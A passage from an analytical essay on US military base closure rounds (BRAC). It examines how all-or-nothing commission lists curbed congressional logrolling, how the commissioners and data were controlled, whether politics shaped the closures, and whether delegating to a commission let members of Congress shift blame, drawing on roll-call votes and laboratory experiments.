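In 2005 the Defense Department proposed 33 major closures, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Disapproving the Recommendations of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission* (2005). Suppose 33 bases like the one in the example are closed, each in a different district. Closing them saves $3.3 billion a year, or $7.6 million per district. The 402 districts without a listed base each gain that amount, and the 33 host districts each lose $52.4 million. Twight describes the aim as putting "the entire package rather than individual bases on the margin".

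The 1995 commission expected to save $1.6 billion a year, or $3.7 million per House district. The 2005 commission expected to save $4.2 billion a year, or $9.7 million per district. Excluding savings from military personnel who would move to other work, the 2005 forecast was about $2.5 billion a year, or $5.7 million per district.

Suppose members could amend the list. One host moves to strike her base, and the other 32 hosts vote with her because they want their own bases struck too. She needs 185 more votes. Striking the base costs each of those members' districts only $0.23 million of a $7.6 million gain, so she can win their votes by promising help with a road or a shipbuilding contract. The next host asks for equal treatment, and the members who have just spared one base find it harder to refuse. After ten removals, the list is worth $5.3 million to each district without a base on it.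 After 32, it is worth $0.23 million, and Congress is again trying to close a single base, which it could not do before.

Members would also have had a plausible argument for removing each base from the list. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record (1995), Rosa DeLauro said that the Army plant at Stratford, Connecticut, was the only place in the country that built the Abrams tank's engine. Stephen Horn said that Long Beach had the Navy's most efficient shipyard. Lane Evans said that the Savanna depot in Illinois had shipped ammunition faster than any other during the Gulf War. Some of these claims may have been correct, but few other members could have checked them in a two-hour debate. If amendments had been allowed, each of these bases could have had a separate vote.

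Amendments nearly undid Armey's own bill in this way, although it named no bases. Four committees amended it in 1988, seeking, among other things, studies of the economic effects on each town, protection for historic sites and hearings in every affected community. Twight judged that the amended bill would have guaranteed the survival of obsolete bases. Armey got the House to vote on a substitute closer to his original text, and it passed by 374 to 39, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Plan to Close Obsolete Bases*. Members could easily support it at that stage because none of them knew which bases the commission would choose.

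Bundling the closures makes logrolling harder to arrange, though it does not by itself make it unaffordable. To defeat the whole list by a simple majority, the 33 hosts would need 185 partners, whose districts would together give up $1.4 billion in savings. Saving the bases is worth $1.7 billion to the hosts, so they could repay every partner and still come out ahead, in much the same proportion as with one base. When each closure gets its own vote, members can grant 33 small favors without ever casting a vote that looks expensive. Rejecting a list means giving up $3.3 billion a year in one recorded vote, and the hosts must strike their bargain together before the deadline.

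The package also makes a veto threat credible. Presidents seldom veto a defense bill over a clause that spares one base, but a president has strong reason to veto a resolution that rejects a list he has just approved. Blocking the list then takes two-thirds of the votes, so the hosts need 257 partners, who would give up $1.95 billion. That is more than the bases are worth to the hosts, so the trade is no longer profitable. If a base were worth more to its host than about two-thirds of its cost, a profitable trade would still be possible even at this threshold.

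### The five roll calls

If members followed these incentives exactly, those who lost bases would vote to disapprove each list and almost everyone else would vote to keep it. The Congressional Research Service gives the final vote in each round:

| Round | Chamber and date of vote | To disapprove the list | To let it stand | Share for disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House, April 18, 1989 | 43 | 381 | 10% |
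| 1991 | House, July 30, 1991 | 60 | 364 | 14% |
| 1993 | Senate, September 20, 1993 | 12 | 83 | 13% |
| 1995 | House, September 8, 1995 | 75 | 343 | 18% |
| 2005 | House, October 27, 2005 | 85 | 324 | 21% |

The first vote offers the closest comparison of how Congress treated a single base and a package. When the Air Force proposed closing Mather by itself, Congress blocked even a study of the idea. The 1988 commission's list included both Mather and Fort Dix, and in April 1989 the House voted almost nine to one against rejecting it. The package rule was not the only change, since an independent commission had also written the list, which would take effect unless Congress rejected it. But the case against closing Mather was no weaker than before, and its defenders could no longer ask Congress to spare Mather alone.

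It is harder to compare the votes with the number of members who lost bases. The 1988 list closed 86 installations, twice the number of votes against it, but many were small sites that no member would have fought for. In 1995 Floyd Spence, the chairman of the House committee that handled the list, counted 28 major closures and 77 realignments, and 75 members voted for disapproval. In 2005 the commission accepted 21 of the 33 major closures that the department had proposed. Its full list affected 182 installations, and 85 members voted for disapproval. In the last two rounds, the opponents outnumbered the major closures but not the affected bases. A large base could also turn several members against a list, because its workers lived in several districts. At least five representatives from northern California fought for McClellan.

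Individual members did not always vote as the example predicts. Joel Hefley of Colorado led the defense of the 1995 list on the House floor, although it included his state's Fitzsimons Army Medical Center and he had opposed closing Lowry Air Force Base and the Pueblo depot in earlier rounds. James Hansen of Utah, whose district had lost a base in every round, also voted for the list. Robert Matsui of Sacramento said he had accepted two earlier lists that closed bases with 10,000 employees in his district, because he thought the process was fair. But he voted to disapprove the 1995 list because he thought the commissioners had been biased. In 2005 Randy Forbes of Virginia voted for disapproval as a protest, although his district stood to gain almost 7,000 military positions.

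As Forbes's district suggests, the example also leaves out large local gains. Realignment moved thousands of jobs to particular bases, so some districts gained far more than a share of the national savings. In 1989 March Air Force Base in California was due to receive 3,420 more employees, many of them from nearby Norton, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Vote Spells End for 86 Bases*. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2005), Sherwood Boehlert of New York defended a list that kept 382 finance jobs in his district and added 600, though he said he was supporting the process and not the jobs. Because of such gains, some of the package's supporters had as much at stake as its opponents.

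Members from states that lost heavily had trouble finding allies. The U.S. Senate resolution *Disapproving the recommendations of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission* (1993) had at least seven sponsors, including both senators from California, South Carolina and New York, but only 12 senators voted for it. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported limited sympathy for California elsewhere, partly because the state had profited from defense spending for decades. If the list had been open to amendment, California's delegation, the largest in the House, would have had many votes to trade. Because Congress had to accept or reject the whole list, the delegation instead had to ask other members to give up all the savings.

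### The price of an all-or-nothing list

The rule protected mistakes as well as sound decisions. In 1995 the Army told the commission that moving the work of Fort Hunter Liggett, in California, would cost $6.7 million and save $12.7 million. Sam Farr, who represented the area, told the House that he had internal Army documents that put the cost at three times that figure and said there would be no savings. The House could act on his evidence only by giving up all 28 major closures and a projected $19.3 billion in savings over 20 years.

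In 2005 the commission seemed unsure about closing Fort Monmouth, a New Jersey base where engineers worked on ways to detect and disarm roadside bombs. Rush Holt, who opposed the closure, told the House that the commission had asked Congress to check whether the closure would harm the fight against terrorism. He expected 70 to 80 percent of the base's scientists and engineers to leave their jobs rather than move. Congress could review the decision, but under the BRAC procedure it could not remove Fort Monmouth from the list.

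Congress also could not add a base that the commission had wrongly spared. Weiss (1991), in *Providing for Consideration of House Joint Resolution 313, Regarding Overseas Base Closures*, regretted that an unfinished Navy port on Staten Island had survived, but he supported the list. Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania told the House in 1995 that he had spent eight years trying to close an Army facility in his old hometown and had testified to the commission three times, but the facility was still not on the list. Solomon Ortiz of Texas argued in the same debate that Congress should at least be able to amend the list. That would have let members correct errors, but also reopened the bargaining over every other base.

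A take-it-or-leave-it list also gives power to whoever writes it. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analyzed this power in 1978, using the example of a school board that proposes a budget to voters. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million, and spending will fall to $6 million if the proposal fails. If she dislikes spending too much and too little equally, she will accept anything up to $14 million, because $14 million and $6 million are equally far from what she wants. A board that wants to spend as much as possible can therefore ask for almost $14 million. It could ask for even more if rejecting the proposal would leave the voter with a worse result.

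Whoever writes a closure list could use up the majority's gain in the same way. Suppose the writer of the 33-base list adds 32 projects that cost taxpayers $100 million a year each and are worth nothing to any district. The 402 districts without a listed base still gain $0.23 million each, so the list should still pass by 402 to 33. Counting the host districts' losses, the projects turn a national gain of $1.32 billion a year into a loss of $1.88 billion a year. The blocking threshold would let the writer add even more such projects.

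BRAC's rules kept the lists well short of this. The commission could recommend only closures and realignments, not a highway or a tax cut, and it had to justify them by the published criteria and force-structure plan. But realignments could include unneeded construction, and after *Dalton v. Specter* courts were unlikely to enforce the criteria.

No single body controlled the list. The Defense Department proposed it, commissioners who did not work for the department revised it, and the president could refuse it. An item that served only the department's interests therefore had to pass review by both the commission and the president. In 2005 the commission left 119 of the department's 190 recommendations unchanged, amended 45, significantly modified 13 and rejected 13. It also added five of its own.

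Congress could also tolerate rejecting a list. The bases would have stayed open at a known cost, and the law already provided for another round two years after those of 1991 and 1993. Members therefore had little reason to accept a list that was worse than waiting.

The votes suggest that no list came near the limit of what a majority would accept. If a list had left the majority with almost no gain, most members would have been nearly indifferent to it, and minor complaints could have made the vote close. Even in 2005, nearly four-fifths of the representatives who voted yes or no let the list stand. That year's gain was less certain than it first appeared, since the commission's forecast of $35.6 billion in savings over 20 years fell to $15.1 billion without the savings on military personnel. Forbes cited the lower figure in explaining his vote, and the 2005 list drew more opposition than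 any other.

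## Who wrote the list and how far politics entered

Since no one could amend a closure list, the people who wrote it had most of the power over individual bases. Congress tried to make them independent of its own members, the Pentagon and the president, with a different rule for each. Congressional leaders could suggest commissioners but had no vote in the commission. From 1991 on, the Pentagon proposed the closures, but the commission could overrule it and had its own staff to check the reasoning. The president appointed the commissioners but could not edit their list.

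### Choosing the commissioners

Because Carlucci had appointed the whole 1988 commission, its independence from his department depended largely on his choices. The 1990 Act gave the appointments to the president, subject to Senate confirmation. As Lockwood explains, the president "should consult" the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader about two seats each, and the two minority leaders about one seat each. He could fill the other two of the eight seats without consulting them, and a third after Congress added a ninth seat for 2005 to avoid ties. The Act did not require a balance between the parties, and the president did not have to follow the leaders' suggestions. In early 2005 Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist recommended two retired officers, John Coburn and Harold Gehman. President George W. Bush nominated Gehman but chose another retired general, Lloyd Newton, instead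 of Coburn.

Formally, the commission was less protected from the president than from Congress or the Pentagon, because he chose its members and chairman. In December 1994 President Clinton met the legal deadline for nominations with a placeholder list that included his deputy defense secretary, then named his real candidates two months later. But no president objected to a commission's list. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Says He Is 'Unlikely' to Overrule Base Closures* (1991) quotes President George H. W. Bush as refusing to "override some decision on a political basis".

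Many commissioners had worked in politics. James Courter, who chaired the 1991 and 1993 commissions, was a former Republican congressman from New Jersey, and the 1995 commission included a former finance chairman of the Democratic National Committee. James Hansen of Utah and James Bilbray of Nevada, both former congressmen, sat on the 2005 commission. According to the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission's *The 2005 Base Closure and Realignment Process*, both withdrew from decisions about their own states. Gehman also withdrew from decisions about Virginia, and Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing official, withdrew from those about California.

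### Staff, criteria and data

No more than a third of the commission's staff could be on loan from the Defense Department. In 2005 the limit was a fifth of the analysts, and a civilian hired directly by the commission had to run each review team. Even with these limits, the commission depended on the department. The 1995 commission began with 15 permanent employees and grew to 75 within three weeks of its chairman's appointment. The one-third limit would have allowed 25 people on loan, but Lockwood describes the temporary staff of about 60 as coming primarily from the military services and the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organization. The department also provided the commission's offices and computers, and nearly all of its data.

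The Pentagon had to justify its choices by eight published criteria. In the 1991 version, four concerned military value:

1. current and future missions, and the effect on readiness
2. the land, buildings and airspace at the base and at the places that would receive its units
3. room for a mobilization or a larger future force
4. cost and manpower

The fifth criterion was how long a closure would take to pay for itself. The last three were its effects on the local economy, on the towns that would receive the units and on the environment. For the 2005 round, Congress required by law that military value be the primary consideration. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) attributes part of the round's high cost to ranking military value above savings.

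The criteria ruled out some arguments but still required a lot of judgment. In 2005 the Army scored 97 installations on 40 attributes, weighted the scores and ranked the bases. Planners then drew up scenarios for moving units to higher-ranked bases and adjusted the results using "military judgment". They could change a base's rank by changing the weights, and someone outside the Army would have needed the underlying data to notice.

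The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, was largely responsible for checking that data. It was renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004. In each round from 1991 on, the GAO had to report on the Pentagon's list and methods while the commission was still working. In 1991 it found the Army's recommendations well supported and the Air Force's adequately documented, but the Navy's records were so poor that the GAO could not independently judge the relative military value of Navy bases. Thomas Eagleton, a former senator on the 1988 commission, had already accused the Navy of "stonewalling" and "getting away with it".

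Poor access to data was also a problem in 2005. The law required the department to hand over all the information behind its list within seven days. Rumsfeld published the list on May 13, but the department treated much of the supporting material as classified or sensitive and did not release it until June 17. The commission began its final votes on August 24, so it had less than ten weeks to use the material. GAO (2005) noted that senior Pentagon leaders had changed some recommendations late in the process, and questioned some of the savings estimates.

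The public could follow much of the commission's work. *Base Closure and Realignment* (Gordon 1992) reports that the 1991 commission held 15 open hearings in Washington and 14 elsewhere, and deliberated with its research staff on television. In 1995 commissioners visited every installation on the list, and anyone could read the Pentagon's documents in the commission's library, which towns used to work out how the department had reached its decisions. The commissioners then voted in public over two days, after the staff had read each recommendation aloud.

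### How much the commissions changed

In 1988 the commission wrote its own list, so there was no Pentagon proposal to compare it with. In 1991 Cheney proposed 43 closures as well as realignments, and the commission's final list had 34 closures and 48 realignments. The commission kept open four bases he had proposed to close: Fort McClellan in Alabama, the naval training center in Orlando, Whidbey Island naval air station and Moody Air Force Base. It decided to realign Fort Dix and Fort Chaffee instead of closing them. But Fort McClellan was one of the largest closures on the 1995 list.

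The 1993 commission recommended 130 closures and 45 realignments, and Lockwood found few differences from the Pentagon's list. In 1995 the Pentagon proposed changes at 146 installations. The commission saved the Air Force's Rome Laboratory in New York. The Air Force also wanted to keep all five of its large maintenance depots, with less work at each, but the commission considered all five for closure or realignment and chose to close those at Kelly and McClellan. According to Mayer's Cato Institute article, about 23,000 civilian jobs were at stake, 12,000 at Kelly and 11,000 at McClellan, the largest civilian losses in the first four rounds.

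Earlier commissions agreed with about 85 percent of the Pentagon's proposals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Skirmishes in the Battle of the Bases*. The 2005 commission accepted a similar share, 86 percent, if the recommendations it amended without significantly modifying count as accepted. It left only 63 percent unchanged, but the Pentagon had bundled as many as 837 separate closures and realignments into its 190 recommendations, and changing one item was enough to make a whole bundle count as amended.

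The commissions could also examine bases that the Pentagon had left off its list. By the 2005 commission's count, they considered 35 such bases in 1991, 72 in 1993, 36 in 1995 and only eight in 2005. One reason may be that Congress had made additions harder. In 1995 a simple majority of commissioners could add a base, but in 2005 it took seven of the nine. Before voting, the 2005 commission also had to give the secretary of defense at least 15 days to explain why he had omitted the base, and at least two commissioners had to visit it.

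### Why Ellsworth stayed open

In May 2005 the Pentagon proposed closing Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. According to Honchul (2005), in *DOD recommends closing two ACC bases, realigning six others*, its 24 B-1 bombers would move to Dyess Air Force Base in Texas, putting the whole B-1 fleet in one place. Ellsworth had 3,800 military and civilian personnel and was the state's second-largest employer, but its defenders mainly argued that the move was bad military strategy. The commissioners agreed with them by 8 to 1, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Ellsworth Air Force Base* (2005).

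The law encouraged that kind of argument, since the commission had to find a substantial deviation from the force-structure plan and the criteria to change a recommendation, and military value came first among the criteria. When the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission rejected a proposal for an Air National Guard station in Birmingham, Alabama, it cited the plan and the first two criteria. Local campaigners used the same terms. In *147th Fighter Wing*, Parr (2005), a retired colonel who had commanded the fighter unit at Ellington Field in Texas, made the case for keeping it there, arguing that the department had "deviated substantially" from its own guidelines and the law.

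The wording is vague enough that commissioners could have used it to justify a decision made for other reasons. Their decision on Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, the same day as the Ellsworth vote, gives some grounds for suspicion. They accepted the Pentagon's plan to remove Cannon's 60 F-16 fighters, but kept the base open until at least 2009 and urged the department to find it a new mission. Current military need is a weak reason to keep a base without its aircraft. The base might have been useful for a future mission, but keeping it open also spared the town an immediate closure.

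### Did political power predict closures?

Individual cases like these cannot show whether well-connected districts did better overall. *The impact of political factors on military base closures* (Beaulier, Hall and Lynch, 2011) used data from the 2005 round and found no evidence that traditional political influences affected closings. The result favors the process, but one round contains few large closures, so a statistical test could easily miss a modest advantage.

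Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures* describes a less reassuring study of the 1991 and 1993 rounds by Marcia Whicker and Nicholas Giannatasio of Rutgers University. They compared the power and ideology of states' congressional delegations and found that only the numbers of House members on the Armed Services, Appropriations and Budget committees mattered. These were highly significant. But large states tend to have more committee members and more bases to lose, so a correlation between states does not show that the members protected any bases. Arnold's finding for 1952 to 1974 is stronger evidence of influence because he compared individual installations.

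Committee seats and seniority also helped predict realignments in a logistic regression covering all five rounds and bases with more than 300 civilian employees. This result is also hard to interpret. The regression tested 22 variables, and local unemployment and location in the South were among the other significant ones. Realignment could either add jobs to a base or remove them.

The evidence on party is clearer, because Cheney produced two lists about a year apart, the first without a commission and the second under the 1990 Act. Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, used regressions to show that the 1990 list was more likely to target districts with Democratic representatives and districts outside swing states. In *The Particularistic President*, they report no such favoritism in the 1991 list.

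The raw figures support the same conclusion. Democrats complained in 1990 that their districts accounted for 98 percent of job losses. The Los Angeles Times' *Not Playing Politics in Base Closings, Cheney Tells Panel* reports that House analysts put the share for the 1991 closures at about 70 percent. Democrats then held about 61 percent of House seats, so this was not far from what an impartial list might have produced. Schwalbe counts recommended closures in 17 Democratic and seven Republican districts in 1991, and in 12 Democratic and ten Republican districts in 1995.

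Because Kriner and Reeves examined the Pentagon's own 1991 list, the commission's later changes cannot explain the improvement. The most likely explanation is that Cheney's department was more careful when it had to apply published criteria and knew that auditors and commissioners would check its work. The outcry over the 1990 list may have made him more careful anyway, and two lists are not enough to separate the two causes. Still, the partisan pattern disappeared when the rules changed under the same administration and secretary.

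Local interests continued to matter when lists reached the House. Schwalbe compared members who had a major base on the closure list with those who did not:

| House vote | Members with a listed base who opposed the list | Other members who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| 1991 | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| 1995 | 38.1% | 16.9% |

Losing a base made a member roughly two to four times as likely to oppose the list, but most members who lost one still voted to let it stand. Members of the armed services committee voted almost exactly like other members.

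### Politics before the list

The military had its own politics over base closures, although BRAC may have reduced interference by Congress. Supporters often say BRAC took politics out of closures, and *Another BRAC Now* (2018) credits the first four rounds with freeing the military from "undue political interference". But Mayer notes that each service resisted closing a redundant base if its work would move to another service's base. In 1995 the Pentagon set up joint groups to look for such savings in six areas, including laboratories and pilot training, but the services could reject their proposals. In 2005 seven joint groups reported directly to a council led by the deputy defense secretary, and they produced 435 of the 837 proposed actions. The 2005 round had broader aims, so the loss of the services' veto does not explain the whole increase in joint proposals, but the veto had probably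 protected a good deal of duplication.

The services may also have agreed in advance on the order in which they would lose bases. Schwalbe cites David Sorenson of the Air War College, who found that in 1990 the service secretaries wanted to shrink at similar rates over the three coming rounds, beginning with the Air Force. The Air Force lost the most bases in 1991 (14), the Navy in 1993 (17), and the Army in 1995 (ten). If Sorenson is right, the timing of some closures depended on a bargain among the services, although the law required the secretary to consider all bases equally. The commissions could correct that only by adding bases to the list, which they did much less often than they accepted the Pentagon's choices.

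The Heritage Foundation's *More Military Bases Need to Be Closed* says that the White House had a similar opportunity to influence the list before publication, and that press reports in 1995 suggested it had taken that opportunity.

Towns lobbied at every stage. Reason's *Washington* describes how defenders of threatened bases flooded the commission with faxes, letters, studies and phone calls in 1993. For the 1995 round, local governments and community groups in southern California spent close to $1 million. Long Beach and Los Angeles spent at least $230,000 of that trying to save the Long Beach Naval Shipyard, which closed anyway. San Diego budgeted $200,000 to keep its bases off the list. By the late 1990s states and cities were hiring Washington consultants for rounds that Congress had not yet authorized.

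If commissions accepted about 85 percent of the Pentagon's list, a town had a much better chance of saving its base by lobbying before the list came out than after. The seven-vote rule of 2005 made early lobbying even more valuable by protecting bases that the Pentagon had left off. Early lobbying could also take place out of public view, because the Pentagon drew up its list in private, whereas the commission worked mostly in public.

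So politics moved to an earlier stage, where it had much less influence. A member of Congress could no longer save a base by attaching a clause to a defense bill, and had to persuade planners or commissioners who did not need that member's vote. The best evidence of continuing influence is of the services protecting their own facilities. The evidence that committee seats still helped is mixed, and the partisan bias of the 1990 list did not reappear in 1991. Even powerful senators could lose facilities, as Robert Byrd did in 1993, when the commission closed an unfinished reserve facility in his home state of West Virginia. Byrd then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee and was famous for bringing federal construction projects to his state.

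## Whether shifting blame explains the closures

Members of Congress created the commissions that closed their own bases. A common explanation is that they were shifting blame, which means arranging a decision so that voters hold someone other than their own representative responsible for the losses. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians try harder to avoid blame than to win credit. One way to avoid blame is to pass the buck, and Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, counts the base-closing commissions among the successes of that strategy. He thinks it works best when the parties largely agree on policy but politicians need a "collective fig leaf" against anger over cutbacks.

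Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, similarly argued that legislators who give a regulatory agency a broad mandate "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for what it later decides. But he offered this as one of several compatible reasons for delegating and did not try to settle which mattered most.

### Other reasons to let a commission decide

Kenneth Mayer analyzed the closures as a case of delegation in a 1995 journal article and again for the Cato Institute in 1999. He notes that legislators traditionally justify delegation by citing their own lack of expertise. That rationale explains little about BRAC, because Congress took the final choice away from the Pentagon, which knew more about bases than anyone else.

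Members might also delegate to bind themselves. A representative may want surplus bases closed and still know that she will fight for her own when the time comes. By voting in advance for a process that is hard to reverse, she makes it harder for herself and every other member to protect their own bases. As Mayer points out, this works only if Congress gives up the power to revisit individual decisions, because otherwise members could fight for their own bases again. Binding would work even if voters blamed her for the closure as much as before, so it does not depend on fooling or calming them.

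A third reason is that members can agree on a rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. Mayer compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. The House easily approved Armey's bill before the commission had chosen any bases, which fits this explanation.

Not knowing which bases will close can protect members of Congress far more than shifting blame does. Suppose that losing a major base lowers a member's chance of reelection by ten percentage points, and that a commission will close a major base in 30 of the 435 House districts. Before the list comes out, a member who knows nothing about her base's prospects faces an average loss of about 0.7 points, instead of the ten she would face if she knew it would close. If voters put half the blame on the commission, her average loss falls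 by only another 0.35 points. But some members knew more than others. Anyone could guess that Fort Douglas was in danger, and for a member who fully expects to lose a base, shifting half the blame cuts the expected loss from ten points to five.

### From voters' anger to members' votes

The case for blame shifting rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Voters punish a member when a local base closes.
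2. They punish the member less when a commission chose the base.
3. Members expect voters to behave this way.
4. Members will therefore accept a process that closes many bases, although they would fight each closure if it came up separately.

Douglas Arnold's book *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) helps explain the second premise. Arnold argued that voters can trace a loss to their representative only if they notice it, can connect it to a government action, and can see what the representative contributed. A base closure easily meets the first two conditions, because thousands of people lose their jobs on a known date as a result of an official decision. The third is harder to meet because members did not usually vote to close a particular base, though voters could see that their representative had failed to save it.

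A member of Congress who fails to save a base looks worse when saving it was possible, as it was after 1977. According to Twight, Congress recognized that the 1977 law had left members no political choice but to resist closures. Under BRAC, a member whose base was on the list could truthfully tell voters that saving it would have required Congress to reject every other closure too.

### What happened at elections

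Emrich (2020), in *The electoral effects of closing military bases*, examined every major BRAC closure and found that the closures did not affect how House incumbents fared in elections. He concludes that members' fears were probably unfounded. In the elections he studied, voters mostly punished the president's party and first-term members. This does not show that voters blamed the president for the closures, because three of the five rounds were followed by midterm elections, when voters usually turn against the president's party anyway.

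Emrich's result fits two different explanations. Voters may never have punished members much for closures, in which case the first premise is false and there was little blame to shift. Or they may have been ready to punish members but accepted that the commission was responsible, in which case BRAC worked as the theory predicts. All of his cases are BRAC closures, so they don't show how voters would have reacted if the Pentagon or Congress had chosen the same bases.

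Outside the United States, Krumins and Zhukov (2026) found that closing Soviet bases increased support for pro-Russian parties over several elections. The effect was larger where the closed base was larger, and strongest in communities with many ethnic Russians. The closures also cut local employment and population substantially. But a foreign army was withdrawing, and the study measured support for parties aligned with that former occupying power. It shows that losing a base can anger voters for years, but not that they vote against their own representative because of it.

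The third premise can hold even if members are wrong about voters. A representative who wrongly believes that a closure will end her career will still want protection from it. Members seem to have taken the danger seriously, since Congress scheduled the 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005 rounds for years without a regular House election. The 1988 commission reported seven weeks after that year's election. Members whose bases were listed therefore had more than a year before they faced the voters. This timing also suggests that they did not expect the commission to absorb all the blame.

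Twight adds that many people saw 1988 as a good moment to act because they could direct anger over closures at the outgoing Reagan administration. This is some of the most direct evidence that blame affected the design of the first round, though it concerns shifting blame to a departing president as much as to a commission.

### Experiments on delegation and punishment

Elections cannot easily show whether delegating a decision reduces blame, because no one can rerun a closure under different rules. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012) tested the idea with students in Zurich who played for real money. Each group of four had 20 points to divide. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave the first and second players nine each and the other two one each. The first player could also hand the decision to the second. One of the remaining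 two players, picked at random, could then spend one point to take away up to seven points from the others.

When first players chose the unfair split themselves, they lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose it, first players lost 1.31 points and second players lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, since 56 percent delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17 percent in a version without it. Delegating also left them with the most points after punishment, an expected 5.93, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

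The effect persisted when other students played the game ten times. Receivers kept punishing mainly the player who had made the unfair choice, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five periods to 66 percent in the last five. In another version, the first player could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. This version is closer to BRAC, since by 1988 Congress had shown that it could close bases only by giving the choice to someone else. First players whose delegates chose the unfair split lost an average of 1.53 points, not significantly more than in the main version.

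Delegating to a die reduced punishment much less than delegating to a person. First players who let a die decide, with a known 40 percent chance of the unfair split, lost 2.98 points when it picked that split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. If voters reason in the same way, a formula that closed bases automatically would have protected members of Congress less than a commission that visibly weighed the evidence.

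Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility, which explained more of the punishment in their games than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. It assigns responsibility according to how much each person raised the probability of the bad result. Suppose voters think that a base has a 1 percent chance of closing. Congress creates a commission, which raises the chance to 10 percent. The commission then lists the base, and closure becomes practically certain. Congress has added nine of the 99 percentage points and the commission 90, so Congress bears about 9 percent of the responsibility. A single member bears even less, since the law would have passed without her vote.

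The experiment differs from BRAC in two ways. The second player gained from the unfair choice, but commissioners had no stake in the savings. The receivers could also punish either player, while voters can vote out their representative but not a commissioner. An experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, is closer to BRAC on the second point. An observer could punish only the person who took the money, and still punished the taker less if an intermediary stood between the taker and the victim. Voters may therefore forgive a member even when they can't punish anyone else.

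Other experiments suggest that shifting blame requires handing over the decision itself, not just its announcement. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, a decision maker kept the choice but a spokesperson could announce it. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives kept more support in a crisis if they accepted blame than if they deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. A legislator who loses a base is in a different position from a governor in a crisis, but the finding suggests that she would gain little by blaming the commission if voters thought she could have prevented the closure.

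### Delegation without anyone to blame

Delegation can also solve a collective dilemma when there is no blame to shift. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon gave each member of a nine-person group 100 tokens per period to keep or put into a common fund. Each token in the fund returned 0.15 tokens to every member, or 1.35 in all. If everyone contributed everything, each person ended with 135 tokens instead of 100, but each could do better by keeping their tokens while the others contributed. Members of Congress who each defend a surplus base face similar incentives.

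The first experiment had 216 participants in 24 groups. In groups that relied on voluntary contributions and could not communicate, the average contribution fell to about 1 percent of the tokens by the twentieth period. Sixteen other groups elected one member each period to decide everyone's contribution. Average contributions in these groups stayed above 85 percent, and 72.8 percent of the elected members' decisions required everyone to contribute all their tokens. The groups succeeded mostly by electing generous people and replacing selfish ones. They reelected 93.3 percent of those who made everyone contribute fully, but only 30 percent of those who made everyone else contribute and gave nothing themselves.

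In a second experiment, players could choose each period whether to accept the elected member's authority, and those who declined still shared in the fund. Contributions averaged 11.4 percent when the players could not talk beforehand and 60 percent when they could. Congress had an advantage over these groups because a majority vote bound everyone, including the 39 representatives who opposed Armey's bill. Its members had also spent more than a year bargaining over the terms.

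Majorities sometimes abused the arrangement. One elected player proposed that five members contribute nothing and the other four give everything, and four others agreed. Such decisions made up only 3.4 percent of the total, but they resemble what Democrats feared from a Republican Pentagon.

So members could have created BRAC simply to escape their dilemma, without expecting to avoid any blame. But in the laboratory everyone gained equally when everyone contributed, whereas a district that lost a large base could end up far worse off. Its representative needed another reason to accept the process. That reason could have been hope that the commission would choose other districts or, once the list came out, protection from blame.

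### Opposing a list that was certain to survive

The vote on a list gave members another way to limit the damage, which was to speak against it. In 1995 Representative Frank Tejeda of San Antonio, which was about to lose Kelly Air Force Base, told the House that his speech probably came "under the rubric of a primal scream". He understood that it was likely to be a "fruitless protest". Mayer argues that such speeches are still useful because legislators often care about being on the right side of an issue, whether or not they win.

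Because a list was almost certain to survive, even a member who privately favored the closures could protest loudly and tell voters at home that he had tried to stop them.

In 1989, 1991 and 1995, most House members who were losing a major base did not vote to reject the list, although a vote to let it stand gave future opponents an easy line of attack. If these members had been terrified of local voters, almost all of them would have voted to reject it. Some may have thought it was enough to have lobbied the commission to keep the base, and others that voters would accept a fair procedure. The votes suggest that by the time a list reached the House, most of these members did not expect to lose their seats over it.

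### The Cold War, the deficit and the calendar

Other changes in the late 1980s might have led to closures even without blame shifting. The Mercatus Center describes record deficits and an "indisputable glut" of bases at the end of the Cold War. Mayer emphasizes that members of Congress already agreed that some bases had to close. He also thinks that spreading the closures over several rounds, mostly announced outside election years, diluted their political cost. Earlier attempts to close bases make it possible to compare these explanations.

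| Attempt | Cold War | Federal deficit | Timing | Could Congress easily save a single base? | Major closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara's lists, 1961–64 | Under way | Small | One of four came shortly before an election | No | Many |
| Brown's list, March 1979 | Under way | Moderate | Off year | Yes | None |
| Test bases, 1987 | Under way | Very large | Off year | Yes | None |
| First BRAC round, 1988–89 | Under way | Very large | Just after an election | No | Many |
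| Cheney's list, 1990 | Ending | Very large | Election year | Yes | None that year |
| 1991 round | Ending | Very large | Off year | No | Many |
| 2005 round | Over | Large | Off year | No | Many |

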